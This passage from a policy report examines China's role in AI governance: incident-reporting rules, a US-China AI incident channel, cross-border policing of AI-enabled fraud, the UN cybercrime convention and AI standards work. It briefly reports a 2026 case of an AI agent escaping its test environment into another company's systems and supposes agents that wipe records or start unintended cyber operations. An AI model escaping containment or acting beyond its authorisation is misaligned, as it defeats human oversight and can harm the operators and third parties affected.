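| 2021 vulnerability rules | A provider learns of a security flaw in its product | Two days | The industry ministry's vulnerability platform |
| 2025 incident measures: critical infrastructure | A "relatively major" incident or worse | One hour | The sector's supervising authority and the police |
| 2025 incident measures: central Party and state bodies | The same | Two hours | The body's own cybersecurity office |
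| 2025 incident measures: other network operators | The same | Four hours | The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration |
| 2023 generative AI measures | A provider finds illegal content or illegal use of its service | None in hours or days | The relevant authorities |

The Chinese government enforces the reporting of software flaws. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that much of the internet relied on, and told the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from the ministry's information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry too.

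The incident measures could apply to some AI failures because they define an incident broadly enough to include damage from software faults. An incident counts as "relatively major" if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than five million yuan. An AI agent that wiped a hospital's records could easily qualify. The operator would have to send a full account within 30 days of dealing with the incident, and the authorities may treat the operator leniently if it took reasonable precautions and reported on time.

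But only damage to a network, its data or its services triggers a report. An agent that breaks out of a test environment but does no harm before engineers stop it would not normally count, and neither would a laboratory's discovery that its unreleased model can design a pathogen. The 2021 rules are no better suited to such cases, because they require reports of security flaws, and a model that carries out a dangerous request exactly as asked may have no security flaw.

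The AI-specific duty in the 2023 measures does not fill this gap because it concerns illegal content and illegal use. The Cyberspace Administration does see some test results before launch because, as Siddiqui and colleagues explain, providers of AI services that could influence public opinion must file their algorithms and security assessments with it. But those assessments deal largely with content, and the 2023 measures do not apply to models that a company uses only internally. Some Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments, but these do not give the regulator a right to the information.

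China's official system therefore collects little about the cases that would be most useful for early warning. As evidence that AI incidents are increasing, Zeng and colleagues cite an OECD monitor, which records a rise from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The monitor draws on news reports, so part of the increase reflects growing press interest in AI, and it cannot include failures that companies did not disclose. To fill the gap, Zeng and colleagues propose requiring companies and research institutes to carry out standardised risk assessments and share relevant information, with international civil aviation's reporting system as a model. Aviation authorities also collect reports of near misses, which the Chinese rules on networks do not provide for.

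### Deciding what may leave the country

The 2021 rules bar people who find or collect vulnerabilities from giving unpublished details to any foreign organisation or individual except the product's provider. A Chinese laboratory that discovers a flaw in an American model may therefore tell the American company, but must wait until the flaw is public before telling the US government's testing institute. People usually cannot publish a flaw until the provider has a fix. Anyone who wants to publish sooner must consult the provider and report to the industry and public security ministries, which assess the case.

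Other laws can also hinder information sharing. Companies need the Cyberspace Administration's approval to export data that the state classes as "important", and separate rules limit giving data to foreign police or courts. These restrictions still allow the government itself to send a warning abroad, but none of the reporting rules sets up a fast procedure for approving one or names an official who could do so overnight.

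Governments have reasons to be cautious about sharing warnings, because rivals can learn from them too. A rival can exploit a newly found flaw until the developer fixes it. A detailed test showing that a model can plan an attack may come close to instructions for carrying it out. Even a general admission of failure shows where a country's systems are weak.

This suspicion is strong on both sides. Microsoft argued in 2022 that China's reporting rules had probably helped Chinese state hackers exploit more previously unknown flaws, because the government now learned of them early. Microsoft inferred this from timing and did not prove it. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for intelligence use after an internal review, so a Chinese official could ask what Washington would do with a Chinese warning. Vulnerability notices have already become part of the rivalry. Xiao recounts that Alibaba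 banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after China's national vulnerability database reported an alleged backdoor in it.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials defended the talks by arguing that they offer valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but Beijing might hesitate to share information because a Chinese security official would fear giving the United States that insight.

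The proposed safeguards mostly limit what is discussed and in how much detail. Xiao would begin with misuse by terrorists and criminal groups, where neither government gains much from the other's failure. Siddiqui and colleagues also recommend talks on keeping dangerous models away from such groups, and separating discussions of commercial product standards from anything that touches national security. Xiao wants scientists to meet online or in third countries, where taking part would not endanger anyone's later travel or academic exchanges.

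Sharing test methods is safer than sharing full results, and sharing summary results is safer than sharing the prompts that produced them. A foreign tester can learn from CAICT's figure of 32.7 per cent, for instance, that these coding models need checking, but an attacker can learn very little from it. If foreign governments learn of a flaw only after the developer has repaired it, they can make little use of it in an attack, but the warning also comes too late to help in an emergency.

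Siddiqui and colleagues point to a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety to prevent unintended detonations, showing that bitter rivals can help each other avoid accidents. AI is a harder case because safety and capability overlap more. A lock that prevents an accidental nuclear explosion does not make the bomb more powerful, but a technique that makes an AI agent more reliable also makes it more useful to an army. This overlap is a good reason to be careful with technical methods for controlling models, but a poor reason to withhold a short message that an agent has escaped human control.

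Zeng and colleagues deal with this problem only lightly. Their appendix lists more than twenty mechanisms, but none would restrict what a recipient may do with the information. A government already worried about exposure would probably want such a rule before it agreed to report anything sensitive.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

For more than two years, China had no regular government channel on AI with the United States, the country whose warnings would matter most to it. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 but held no other official dialogue on AI before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Biden and Xi did agree in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue between their governments.

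US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng prepared the next step in talks in New York on 20 September (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). The two countries' economic officials discussed exchanging information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

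Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to China's account of the talks, reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), he proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. At the end of the visit, the governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents.

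*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the U.S. and Chinese statements, which are almost identical. The main difference is that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, where the Chinese text has "artificial intelligence". The channel is supposed to cover AI incidents generally, though the White House's wording could be misread as limiting it to machines far more capable than people. Neither statement defines an incident.

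According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in control. He also confirmed that each side would be able to alert the other directly to serious incidents. This is close to what Xiao had requested two months earlier. However, Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

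A week after Bessent's speech, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Staffing matters because economic officials negotiated the arrangement, and few of them can judge a technical report about a misbehaving model. Xiao writes that in both countries, companies, universities and specialist groups know most about frontier risks, while governments have the power to act.

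Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and for AI to always remain under human control. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. The tone was warm, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). At the summit, Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His position is compatible with a two-country channel, but much harder to reconcile with a UN monitoring network like the one Zeng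 and colleagues want.

The September agreement is still China's most concrete progress on exchanging risk information with another leading AI power. In principle, it gives China a channel for sending warnings. It also weakens the claim that the United States simply refuses to deal with China on AI, since the same administration that restricts China's access to chips has agreed to communicate with it about AI risks.

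### Acting on a warning

Xiao cites a 2026 incident to argue that governments should be in contact. During a test, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Xiao says an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it.

The case is good evidence that AI agents can cause trouble outside the company that tests them. It is a weaker argument for an official channel, because Xiao mentions no contact between the two governments. The Chinese contribution was a model its developer had already made freely available, so nobody needed Beijing's permission to use it. If a Chinese agent had escaped into a foreign company's systems in the same way, its developer could have told that company about any flaw the agent had exploited. But the developer might not have been required to tell its own regulator unless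 the escape also caused serious damage in China.

An official channel would matter more where one government could mistake an accident for an attack. Xiao describes how an AI system might give a false warning or start an unintended cyber operation, and the other side, with little time and little trust, might retaliate. A prompt message that the operation was a malfunction could prevent retaliation, but only if the recipient believes it, and a government that had attacked deliberately would also have reason to send that message.

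Technical evidence could make such a message more credible. So could a record of honest reports about smaller incidents, which is a reason to use the channel often and for minor matters. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology in the United States, argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Experience with military hotlines supports this. A line existed in February 2023, but relations were bad, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

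Someone must also have the legal power to stop a dangerous system. AI Safety in China reports that Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council, China's cabinet, to have explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. Zhou would attach strict conditions to prevent abuse and would introduce the power after China passes a comprehensive AI law. The Chinese state can already put heavy pressure on companies without such a law, but a published power with clear conditions would help foreign governments know which Chinese body could act on their warnings and when.

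## Police and judicial cooperation on crimes that use AI

Prosecuting a crime that involved AI takes more information than warning another government about a faulty AI system, because a criminal court needs proof of who did what. Much of that proof is often abroad. Maras (2026) writes in *AI crime*, an article for the UN's crime research institute, that criminals use AI to extend their reach, hide their activity and enter illegal markets that were once harder to break into. A fraudster with these tools has little reason to live in the same country as the victims.

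Language barriers once limited fraud, but AI now writes and speaks many languages fluently (Interpol, *Spotlight Cybercrime Innovation*). In one Chinese case, a gang used automated voice calls to take 35.86 million yuan from 1,437 people, according to *Research on artificial intelligence crime and China's countermeasures* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025). In another, an employee in Hong Kong transferred 200 million Hong Kong dollars after a video meeting in which every other participant was a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person.

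A recording of that meeting would show the faces of innocent executives. To find the offenders, police would need account, payment and log-in records from the company whose software made the fakes. Automated break-ins raise the same problem because attackers often work through rented servers in several countries. Companies may delete their logs within weeks. If a gang runs a freely available model on its own computers, no company has logs of its use, and police must seize the machines.

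Nobody knows how common these crimes are. Gao and his co-authors, all from the Beijing police, judged that AI could play a part in 214 of 1,071 main categories of police case, but this doesn't measure how many crimes involve AI. They also quote a 3,000 per cent rise in deepfake fraud in 2023, a figure from Qi'anxin, which sells security products. Their account of an AI-driven attack that paralysed Tokyo's subway in May 2023 has no clear source, and such an attack would have been news worldwide.

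In August 2023, the Ministry of Public Security reported that police had solved 79 cases of AI face-swapping involving 515 suspects. Police solved 391,000 telecom and online fraud cases in the first eleven months of that year. The recorded share that used AI face-swapping is tiny, although the two counts cover different periods and police may often miss the use of AI.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose a gang in a Southeast Asian scam centre telephones 200 older people in Hangzhou, imitating their grandchildren's voices, and takes 30 million yuan. The gang cloned the voices with an American company's AI model and keeps its victim lists on a server rented from a cloud company in an EU country. The Hangzhou police have the victims' statements and bank records, but need to get almost all the other evidence from abroad.

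| What investigators need | Who asks whom | Where the request can stall |
|---|---|---|
| A stop to the deletion of logs | China's Ministry of Public Security asks American and European police, for instance through Interpol | The other side may answer too late |
| Account details and voice files from the model company | China's Ministry of Justice asks the US Department of Justice | An American judge normally has to issue a warrant for content |
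| A copy of the server | China's Ministry of Justice, or its Foreign Ministry if there is no treaty, asks the EU country | Officials or a court may ask how China will treat the accused |
| A raid, the gang's computers and the suspects | The Ministry of Public Security asks the local police | Local officials or an armed group may protect the centre |
| Victims' evidence, if the Southeast Asian country holds the trial | That country asks China | Chinese authorities must approve what leaves China |

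To get evidence from the United States, police in Hangzhou must go through mutual legal assistance. They draft a request, their superiors review it, and the Ministry of Justice sends it. The American reply may show only that someone logged in from a server in Europe, in which case the police must start again with a second country. Each round can take months.

Investigators must also prove that the voices were synthetic and came from this gang's account. Gao and colleagues want mandatory labels on AI-generated material and more transparent models, partly because forensic experts have to explain their conclusions in court.

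### Chinese controls on evidence going abroad

Three Chinese laws control what evidence and other assistance China may give foreign countries. Article 4 of one of them, the International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law (2018), bars assistance that harms China's sovereignty, security or public interest. The competent Chinese authority must also consent before foreign bodies carry out criminal proceedings in China, or before people and organisations in China give evidence to a foreign country.

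Article 36 of the Data Security Law (2021) requires organisations and individuals to get official approval before giving any data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency. The rule also applies outside criminal cases. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law (2021) repeats the requirement for personal information. Fines under the Data Security Law can reach five million yuan. For serious breaches of the Personal Information Protection Law, a company can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of its previous year's turnover.

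These three articles matter if the Southeast Asian country prosecutes the gang and needs Chinese bank records. A Chinese bank that sent the records straight to the foreign prosecutor could break all three. The prosecutor must go through the Chinese authorities, and none of the articles gives those authorities a deadline. The articles don't stop the Hangzhou police from seeking help abroad.

China, like other countries, wants control over evidence on its territory. The US CLOUD Act, passed in March 2018, lets American authorities order American providers to hand over data they store abroad. China's law followed seven months later and gives Chinese companies a legal reason to refuse such orders. But it also makes it harder for China to ask foreign companies for quick, direct help, because Chinese companies are not allowed to offer the same help in return.

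### Foreign grounds for refusal

Many countries help only if the conduct would also be a crime under their own law, a condition known as dual criminality. The hypothetical fraud easily meets this condition, but a request about AI-made rumours often would not, because China punishes some false statements that other countries protect as free speech. Chinese law sets the same condition, and China can refuse foreign requests that don't meet it.

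Human rights concerns are a bigger obstacle to extraditing suspects to China than to sharing evidence with it. In *Liu v. Poland* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Poland could not extradite a Taiwanese man whom China wanted over an international telecom-fraud network. The court found reports of torture in Chinese detention so credible and consistent that he did not have to show he would be targeted personally. The ruling does not prevent European countries from sending China evidence, but their officials have reason to check how China will use it.

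China also lacks criminal-assistance treaties with more than half of the world's countries. It has had an agreement with the United States since the early 2000s, but many other countries have no treaty duty to help, so China must rely on diplomacy and a promise to return the favour.

### The Budapest and UN conventions

China could fill many of these gaps at once by joining a convention with many members. The most important one in force is the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, which had about 70 members by early 2024. China did not help write it and could join only by invitation.

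Chinese experts often admire the convention's legal quality, and some say it helped shape China's own cybercrime laws. *Towards a UN-Centric Cybercrime Treaty* (Zhang and Creemers, 2024), a study of Chinese interests in the UN talks, describes their main objection as political. These experts see the convention as the work of a few Western states and fear that its spread would weaken the UN. Like China, India did not negotiate the text, which is partly why it has stayed out, although its laws already match the convention.

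Chinese scholars dislike Article 32b more than any other provision. It lets police in one member country obtain data stored in another without its government's approval, if the person or company with lawful authority over the data agrees. Some scholars call this a breach of judicial sovereignty, and others fear that foreign spies could use it by pressuring a company to consent.

The UN convention came from a 2019 Russian resolution, which passed by a margin of 19 votes against Western opposition. China played a prominent part in drafting it. It held one of the drafting committee's 13 vice-chair positions, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*, and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) lists it among 17 states that named experts to check the text's consistency across languages.

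Zhang and Creemers argue that China's first aim was simply to have a UN treaty. It also wanted the treaty to protect state sovereignty and to cover ordinary crimes that people commit online. The last aim reflected the work of Chinese courts, where the ten most common types of cybercrime conviction from 2016 to 2018 were all ordinary crimes, led by fraud at 31.8 per cent and gambling at 10.5 per cent. The final text protects sovereignty and makes online fraud an offence, but not online gambling.

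| | Budapest Convention | UN Convention against Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 2001 | December 2024 |
| In force | Since 2004 | No |
| China's position | Not a member | Signed on 25 October 2025, has not ratified |
| Main offences | Attacks on computers and data, forgery, fraud, child sexual abuse material, copyright | Mostly similar, without copyright but with grooming, intimate images and money laundering |
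| Sharing electronic evidence | For any crime | For the convention's offences and any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Taking non-public data from abroad without asking that state | Allowed with lawful consent | No such provision |
| Urgent requests | Contact points available at all hours | The same, once in force |

*The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries had signed the UN convention by early December 2026, but only three had ratified it. The convention takes effect on the ninetieth day after the 40th ratification. The EU's own ratification would not count towards the 40, according to the treaty text in the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, in *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025), expected the process to take several years.

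China has not hurried to ratify the UN Convention against Cybercrime either. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* still showed no Chinese ratification on 23 November 2026, almost 13 months after China signed. China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November, about four months after states signed it, but Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) does not list the cybercrime convention among that day's votes.

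Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji (2026) of Fudan University, in an article on the UN as the "main channel" for AI governance, call the convention the only global "hard law" in internet and digital governance. That is premature, because the convention is not yet in force and binds nobody. It would also do little for the Hangzhou police at first. Thailand, Cambodia and Laos have signed it, but Myanmar and the United States have not. Vietnam, one of the three countries that have ratified it, says it will apply the convention according to its own law, on the basis of cooperation agreements and reciprocity.

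### What Chinese police and legal scholars propose

There is little Chinese work on cross-border AI crime. Studies of foreign electronic evidence mostly cover cybercrime in general. Those on AI crime concentrate on Chinese law, and a typical one is Shi's *Criminal Regulation of AI Crimes*, a conference paper from Wuhan University on how China's offence of assisting online crime applies to AI.

Gao and colleagues, from the Beijing police, discuss cooperation only briefly. They blame its weakness on geopolitics, cultural and ethical differences, competing views of technology and security, and a lack of suitable mechanisms. For example, China insists on sovereignty over data, while the United States gives companies and other groups more say. Gao and colleagues don't mention that Chinese law itself slows the release of evidence.

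They recommend using high-level visits and regular meetings to discuss AI safety, cross-border crime, fugitives and stolen money. Police would share research, write common rules and exchange information in real time through a database of AI crimes. The proposal leaves out who would run the database, how a country could use another's data, and how the data would pass the three Chinese controls. It also doesn't mention the UN convention, which the General Assembly had adopted four days before the authors submitted their revised manuscript.

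A common definition of AI crime would be a sensible start, because the database needs one. Gao and colleagues distinguish crimes people commit with AI, crimes against AI systems, and crimes an AI system might one day commit by itself. They accept that nobody has yet seen the third kind, and nearly all their cases belong to the first. For these, police could add a standard label to existing fraud or hacking cases without needing a new offence, which would at least let countries compare their numbers.

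Legal scholars have gone further on electronic evidence. Xie Dengke (2025), a law professor at Jilin University, compares three ways to obtain it from abroad:

- Mutual legal assistance respects the other country's sovereignty, but its conditions are strict and its procedures slow.
- Direct collection over the internet is fast but can violate another country's sovereignty and cause a diplomatic dispute.
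- Help from private companies is also fast and less intrusive, but a company may break one country's law by obeying another's.

Liang Kun, of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, wrote that Chinese rules had let police collect foreign data remotely and unilaterally, contrary to the position China's diplomats defend abroad. He wants strict limits on this practice. Police could still extract some data online and carry out remote searches with consent, but they could conduct secret technical searches only under tight controls. In return, China would simplify legal assistance or arrange for data to be disclosed across borders more directly. Police rules in force since 2019 partly meet his proposal by limiting online extraction to published data and data on computers inside China.

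Liang's plan is more useful than the database because it addresses the delay in the Hangzhou case. The UN convention would also help by providing round-the-clock contact points, urgent preservation of data and a legal basis for joint investigations. But it leaves the three Chinese controls in place, so China would still need its own fast approval procedure.

Gao and colleagues want police universities to offer degrees in AI security and to train Chinese investigators who understand both technology and law. China also trains foreign police. At the annual police forum in Lianyungang in September 2024, its public security minister, Wang Xiaohong, offered to train 3,000 foreign officers over the following year. Gao and colleagues say the forum's participants have jointly called for more cooperation on AI risks.

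### The campaign against scam centres in northern Myanmar

China's campaign against telecom fraud with the authorities in Myanmar shows how much police can do without new AI rules. Mass handovers of suspects began in September 2023. In January 2024 the Ministry of Public Security said that Myanmar had handed over 41,000 suspects during 2023. By late 2024 it said that more than 53,000 Chinese suspects had been arrested and that the large scam compounds near the Chinese border were gone.

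Gao and colleagues present China's cooperation with Myanmar as a success against AI-enabled fraud, guided by a toolkit that Interpol and the UN crime institute published in June 2023. That is hard to believe, because the toolkit advises police on using AI responsibly, and they don't explain how it contributed to any arrest. The police needed access to the compounds, the suspects and their computers, and ordinary fraud law was enough to hold the suspects.

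Policing was only one cause. An alliance of armed groups attacked Myanmar's army in October 2023, promised to destroy the scam centres and captured their main base, Laukkai, in January 2024. China also has far more influence over this border region than over the United States or the European Union. According to a ministry notice that Gao and colleagues cite, reported fraud in China had been falling since August 2023, just before the mass handovers began, so other measures probably also helped.

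The number of arrests is also a poor measure of how many organisers the police caught. In August 2023 the UN human rights office estimated that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar might have been forced to work in online scams, so some of those handed over may have been victims. Many gangs moved their work to other places, including the Thai border and Cambodia. Raids can shut down a compound, but records from payment, cloud and AI companies would help police find the owners and track them when they move.

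### Human rights and the proposed AI offences

Rights groups and technology companies fear that the UN convention will help governments pursue their critics. The Global Network Initiative's *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention* warns that governments already use cybercrime laws to widen surveillance, restrict speech and pursue opponents abroad. The four-year sentence threshold for sharing evidence adds to this concern because each country sets its own sentences. In China, inciting subversion can carry a sentence of five years or more, so a request for an exile's messages could meet the threshold.

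Supporters reply that the convention forbids using it to suppress human rights, including freedom of expression. A country may refuse a request if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, or if it has good reason to think the real purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions. The European Parliament approved the treaty in May 2026 by 497 votes to 91, according to its *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2026).

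These safeguards should work well when China asks a country with independent courts. They offer much less protection when both governments punish dissent, because neither has to refuse the other's requests. Outside scrutiny could help, but in January 2026 governments failed to agree on how far independent groups may take part in the convention's meetings. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that some proposals would also limit references to particular countries.

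The dispute has now moved to a possible protocol, an additional agreement that could create new offences. In August 2026 China proposed making it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI. Except for the reference to AI, this repeats China's proposal during the original negotiations to criminalise the "dissemination of false information", which The Record reported in *China proposes UN treaty criminalizes ‘dissemination of false information’*. The treaty did not include that proposal.

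Chinese scholars disagree about how important such offences are. Zhang and Creemers found that some would give them lower priority than sovereignty and ordinary online crime, where agreement is more likely. During the original talks, China did not co-sponsor Russian-backed articles on extremism and similar offences, though it supported a vaguely worded article on threats to public safety.

China's proposal could also make providers of advertising, technical support and payment services liable if they knew or should have known that criminals were using them. This might encourage companies to look for scams sooner, but "should have known" is a low standard for a criminal offence. China's own offence of assisting online crime requires actual knowledge, although courts can infer it from the circumstances.

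The EU wants evidence of a gap in the UN cybercrime convention before states add offences, and would limit any new ones to clearly defined cyber conduct. Norway, Britain and New Zealand take similar positions. The United States doubts that talks should go ahead before the convention takes effect, while Russia has proposed a much longer list of crimes, according to CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements*. *The UN cybercrime treaty and AI* (Marotta and Madnick, 2025) compares the convention with more than 70 documented AI incidents, which is one way to look for gaps.

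The convention already covers fraud with a cloned voice, because it covers deception through a computer system for financial gain. Sexual deepfakes of adults are a better case for a new rule. The convention's offence on intimate images concerns recordings that were private when made, which hardly describes a computer-generated image. South Korea's 2024 deepfake scandal, which Gao and colleagues cite, shows that the harm is real, but China's best-known AI proposal concerns false information.

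Governments will discuss the protocol from 18 to 29 January 2027, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Draft EU submission in view of the formal session* (2026). They cannot adopt one soon because the convention must first have 60 members.

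## Taking part in international ethics and safety standards

China can shape AI rules through technical standards, which governments don't have to sign or ratify as they do the cybercrime convention. Most standards are voluntary, but companies write them into contracts, auditors certify compliance with them, and regulators use them to add detail to laws. The EU, for example, relies on standards to specify what its AI Act requires of high-risk systems. Companies that help write a standard see it early and can steer it towards methods they already use.

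### How an AI standard is made

The main forum is SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and IEC whose members are national standards bodies. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024), the committee held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018 and had more than 800 experts by 2024. The plan gives the number of participating members, who must vote on drafts, as 40 in one place and 45 in another. China has one vote, like every other member.

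ISO describes six stages for a full international standard:

1. A member proposes a project, and the participating members vote on it for three months. A majority must approve, and at least five must promise active support and nominate experts.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft under a convenor, who leads the group. The experts act for themselves, not for their countries.
3. The national bodies comment and vote on a committee draft, sometimes in several rounds.
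4. All ISO members can vote on the next draft, again for three months. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes go against it.
5. The members take a final yes-or-no vote within two months, with the same thresholds.
6. ISO publishes the standard.

This typically takes two to four years, according to Wei, Higgins and colleagues (2025) in *全球人工智能标准发展报告* ("Global AI Standards Development Report"), which the World Internet Conference published in November. Wei Kai, who led the report with John Higgins, heads the AI institute at CAICT, so he was partly describing his own organisation's work. SC 42 also issues technical specifications, for subjects still developing, and technical reports, which only give information. Both go through fewer rounds of voting.

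Each country then decides whether to adopt the text word for word, adopt it with changes, or write something else. China's general guidelines on risk management are identical to ISO's. European bodies adopted ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on managing AI risks, in 2024. China instead wrote its own standard, GB/T 46347-2025, which borrows from ISO/IEC 23894 and adds a system for scoring how well an organisation manages AI risks, as explained in *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work.

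A country has the most influence before the final votes, when a few people decide what goes into the draft. The project editor writes the text and proposes an answer to each comment. The convenor runs the meetings and judges when the experts agree. A secretariat manages the documents, timetable and ballots. Regular attendance also matters, because experts who miss a meeting cannot defend their comments. Only about 250 people attend SC 42's plenary meetings, half of them online, so regular attendees probably have more say than you would expect from the membership figures.

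Convenors can influence future standards too, because every working group in SC 42 plans its coming work once a year. In 2024 the group on data was considering a common way to describe data and models. By December 2025 a Chinese expert convened the group, and Chinese experts were leading a project on how to describe machine-learning models. The project may not have come from the group's plan, but a project like this is the usual way for a planned item to become a standard.

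### China's part in SC 42, the ITU and IEEE

China is well established in all three main AI standards bodies. The figures for SC 42 come from SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), and most of the others from Wei and colleagues.

| Body | China's part | Total for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | More than 100 experts, convenors of two of the five main working groups, six published documents and five more in progress (December 2025) | More than 800 experts (2024), 45 published standards (2026) |
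| ITU | CAICT says it has promoted 100 international standards, 53 of them published (November 2025) | More than 120 published AI standards (April 2025) |
| IEEE | SenseTime says it leads groups on computer vision, face recognition, AI chips and other subjects (November 2025) | No published national shares |

Chinese experts have led six of SC 42's published standards, or about 13 per cent, going by the total of 45 on iTeh Standards' catalogue page, *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*. Only two of the six are full international standards, one on a process for ensuring data quality and the other on knowledge engineering. Two more are technical specifications and two are technical reports. Most of the six deal with technical foundations, and only the specification on controllability is mainly about safety.

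The United States holds the central posts. Its national body, ANSI, runs the secretariat, and the American chair, Wael Diab, will serve until the end of 2027, according to ISO. The two groups with Chinese convenors work on data and computing methods. SESEC mentions no Chinese convenor for the group on trustworthiness, although Chinese experts can lead projects there.

A chair cannot decide a committee's direction alone. For example, a Chinese expert, Yu Yuntao, chairs another ISO/IEC subcommittee, which works on brain-computer interfaces. SESEC reports that Japan, the United States and Britain questioned the scope of the subcommittee's work, and that a special group now has to clarify it.

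The ITU suits China because governments are its members and telecom companies also do much of the drafting. Member states must approve standards that affect regulation, while technical ones can go through a faster online procedure. China Telecom and CAICT were among the organisations behind a resolution on AI standards for telecoms, which the ITU's standards assembly adopted in late 2024. CAICT's figures show that it is very active, but they don't give a reliable Chinese share of the ITU's output, because promoting a standard can mean less than leading it and the 100 standards counted may not all be ITU standards.

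Many of IEEE's AI projects are "entity" projects, in which companies and other organisations take part instead of individuals. This favours large firms that can afford to send staff for years. SenseTime's involvement in the work on face recognition is sensitive abroad because the United States put the company on an export blacklist in 2019 over its alleged role in the surveillance of Uyghurs. Its work in IEEE shows that such a listing does not always shut a Chinese company out of an international body, even one based in the United States.

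### The gaps Chinese analysts report

Given this record, Chinese analysts cannot easily blame exclusion for China's difficulties with standards. Wei and colleagues mostly present the obstacles as problems that every country shares: technology moves too fast, companies have conflicting interests, governments have different ideas about AI, and developing countries are largely absent. Practitioners are blunter. At a symposium in Beijing in April 2026, attended by people from Huawei, Alibaba and other companies, participants discussed Chinese AI firms' poor alignment with international standards, their weak ability to adapt to foreign rules, and poor coordination between technical standards and industrial use, SESEC reported.

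China has many domestic standards to align with international ones. By December 2025 its national plan included 344 AI standards, 136 of them national and 208 for particular sectors. Chinese experts had led or were leading 11 projects in SC 42. Wei and colleagues propose that each government publish a roadmap matching national resources to the international agenda. China has also revised its rules so that it can adopt international standards from ISO, IEC and the ITU unchanged or convert them into national ones.

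A project on the risks of generative AI shows why better coordination may not be enough. Chinese experts lead work on an international technical specification on the subject, numbered 25568. Specialists from Alibaba Cloud contribute to it and are also the main drafters of a proposed national standard, which they based on the international text. But one of them told a meeting in December 2025 that China probably could not apply the international technical requirements directly, and that the changes needed would be too large for the national standard to count even as a modified adoption. Many of the Chinese experts present also wanted to publish the national standard first, to gain an early lead.

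China may not adopt an international standard whose development its own experts led. A likely reason is that China's rules on political content require checks that a foreign company managing the same risks would not need. Europe is doing something similar. Wei and colleagues report that the chair of Europe's AI standards committee said in Shanghai in July 2025 that Europe would use existing international standards and also develop its own to fit the AI Act. A government that writes detailed AI laws will usually need some standards that match them.

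Incompatible definitions and tests are a separate problem. Wei and colleagues give the example of deepfake detectors. Countries and manufacturers do not agree on how accurate a detector must be, what test procedure to use, or what makes a good set of test videos. A detector can therefore pass in one country and fail in another, and neither country has much reason to accept the other's result. There is also no agreed way to measure whether people can understand how a large model reached an answer.

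Wei and colleagues propose regular meetings between the main standards bodies to find overlaps and plan joint projects. China has also built a library of AI standards and terms, which the journal *China Standardization* announced in *China launches the global AI standards library and terminology library* (2026). A library of terms can help drafters notice when two standards use a word differently, but the drafters must still agree on a meaning.

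The third gap, uneven involvement by companies, is partly a matter of money. Wei and colleagues write that some hardware makers and cloud providers prefer closed systems that keep customers from switching. Model developers don't want to reveal how their algorithms work, and customers worry about the cost of complying. The proposed remedies are public funds for experts who take part in international work, rewards for real contributions, and industry alliances that agree on a common position. Funds would help a small company that cannot pay for travel, but would do little to persuade a cloud company to give up an advantage over its rivals. Rewards could encourage people to submit many proposals of little use.

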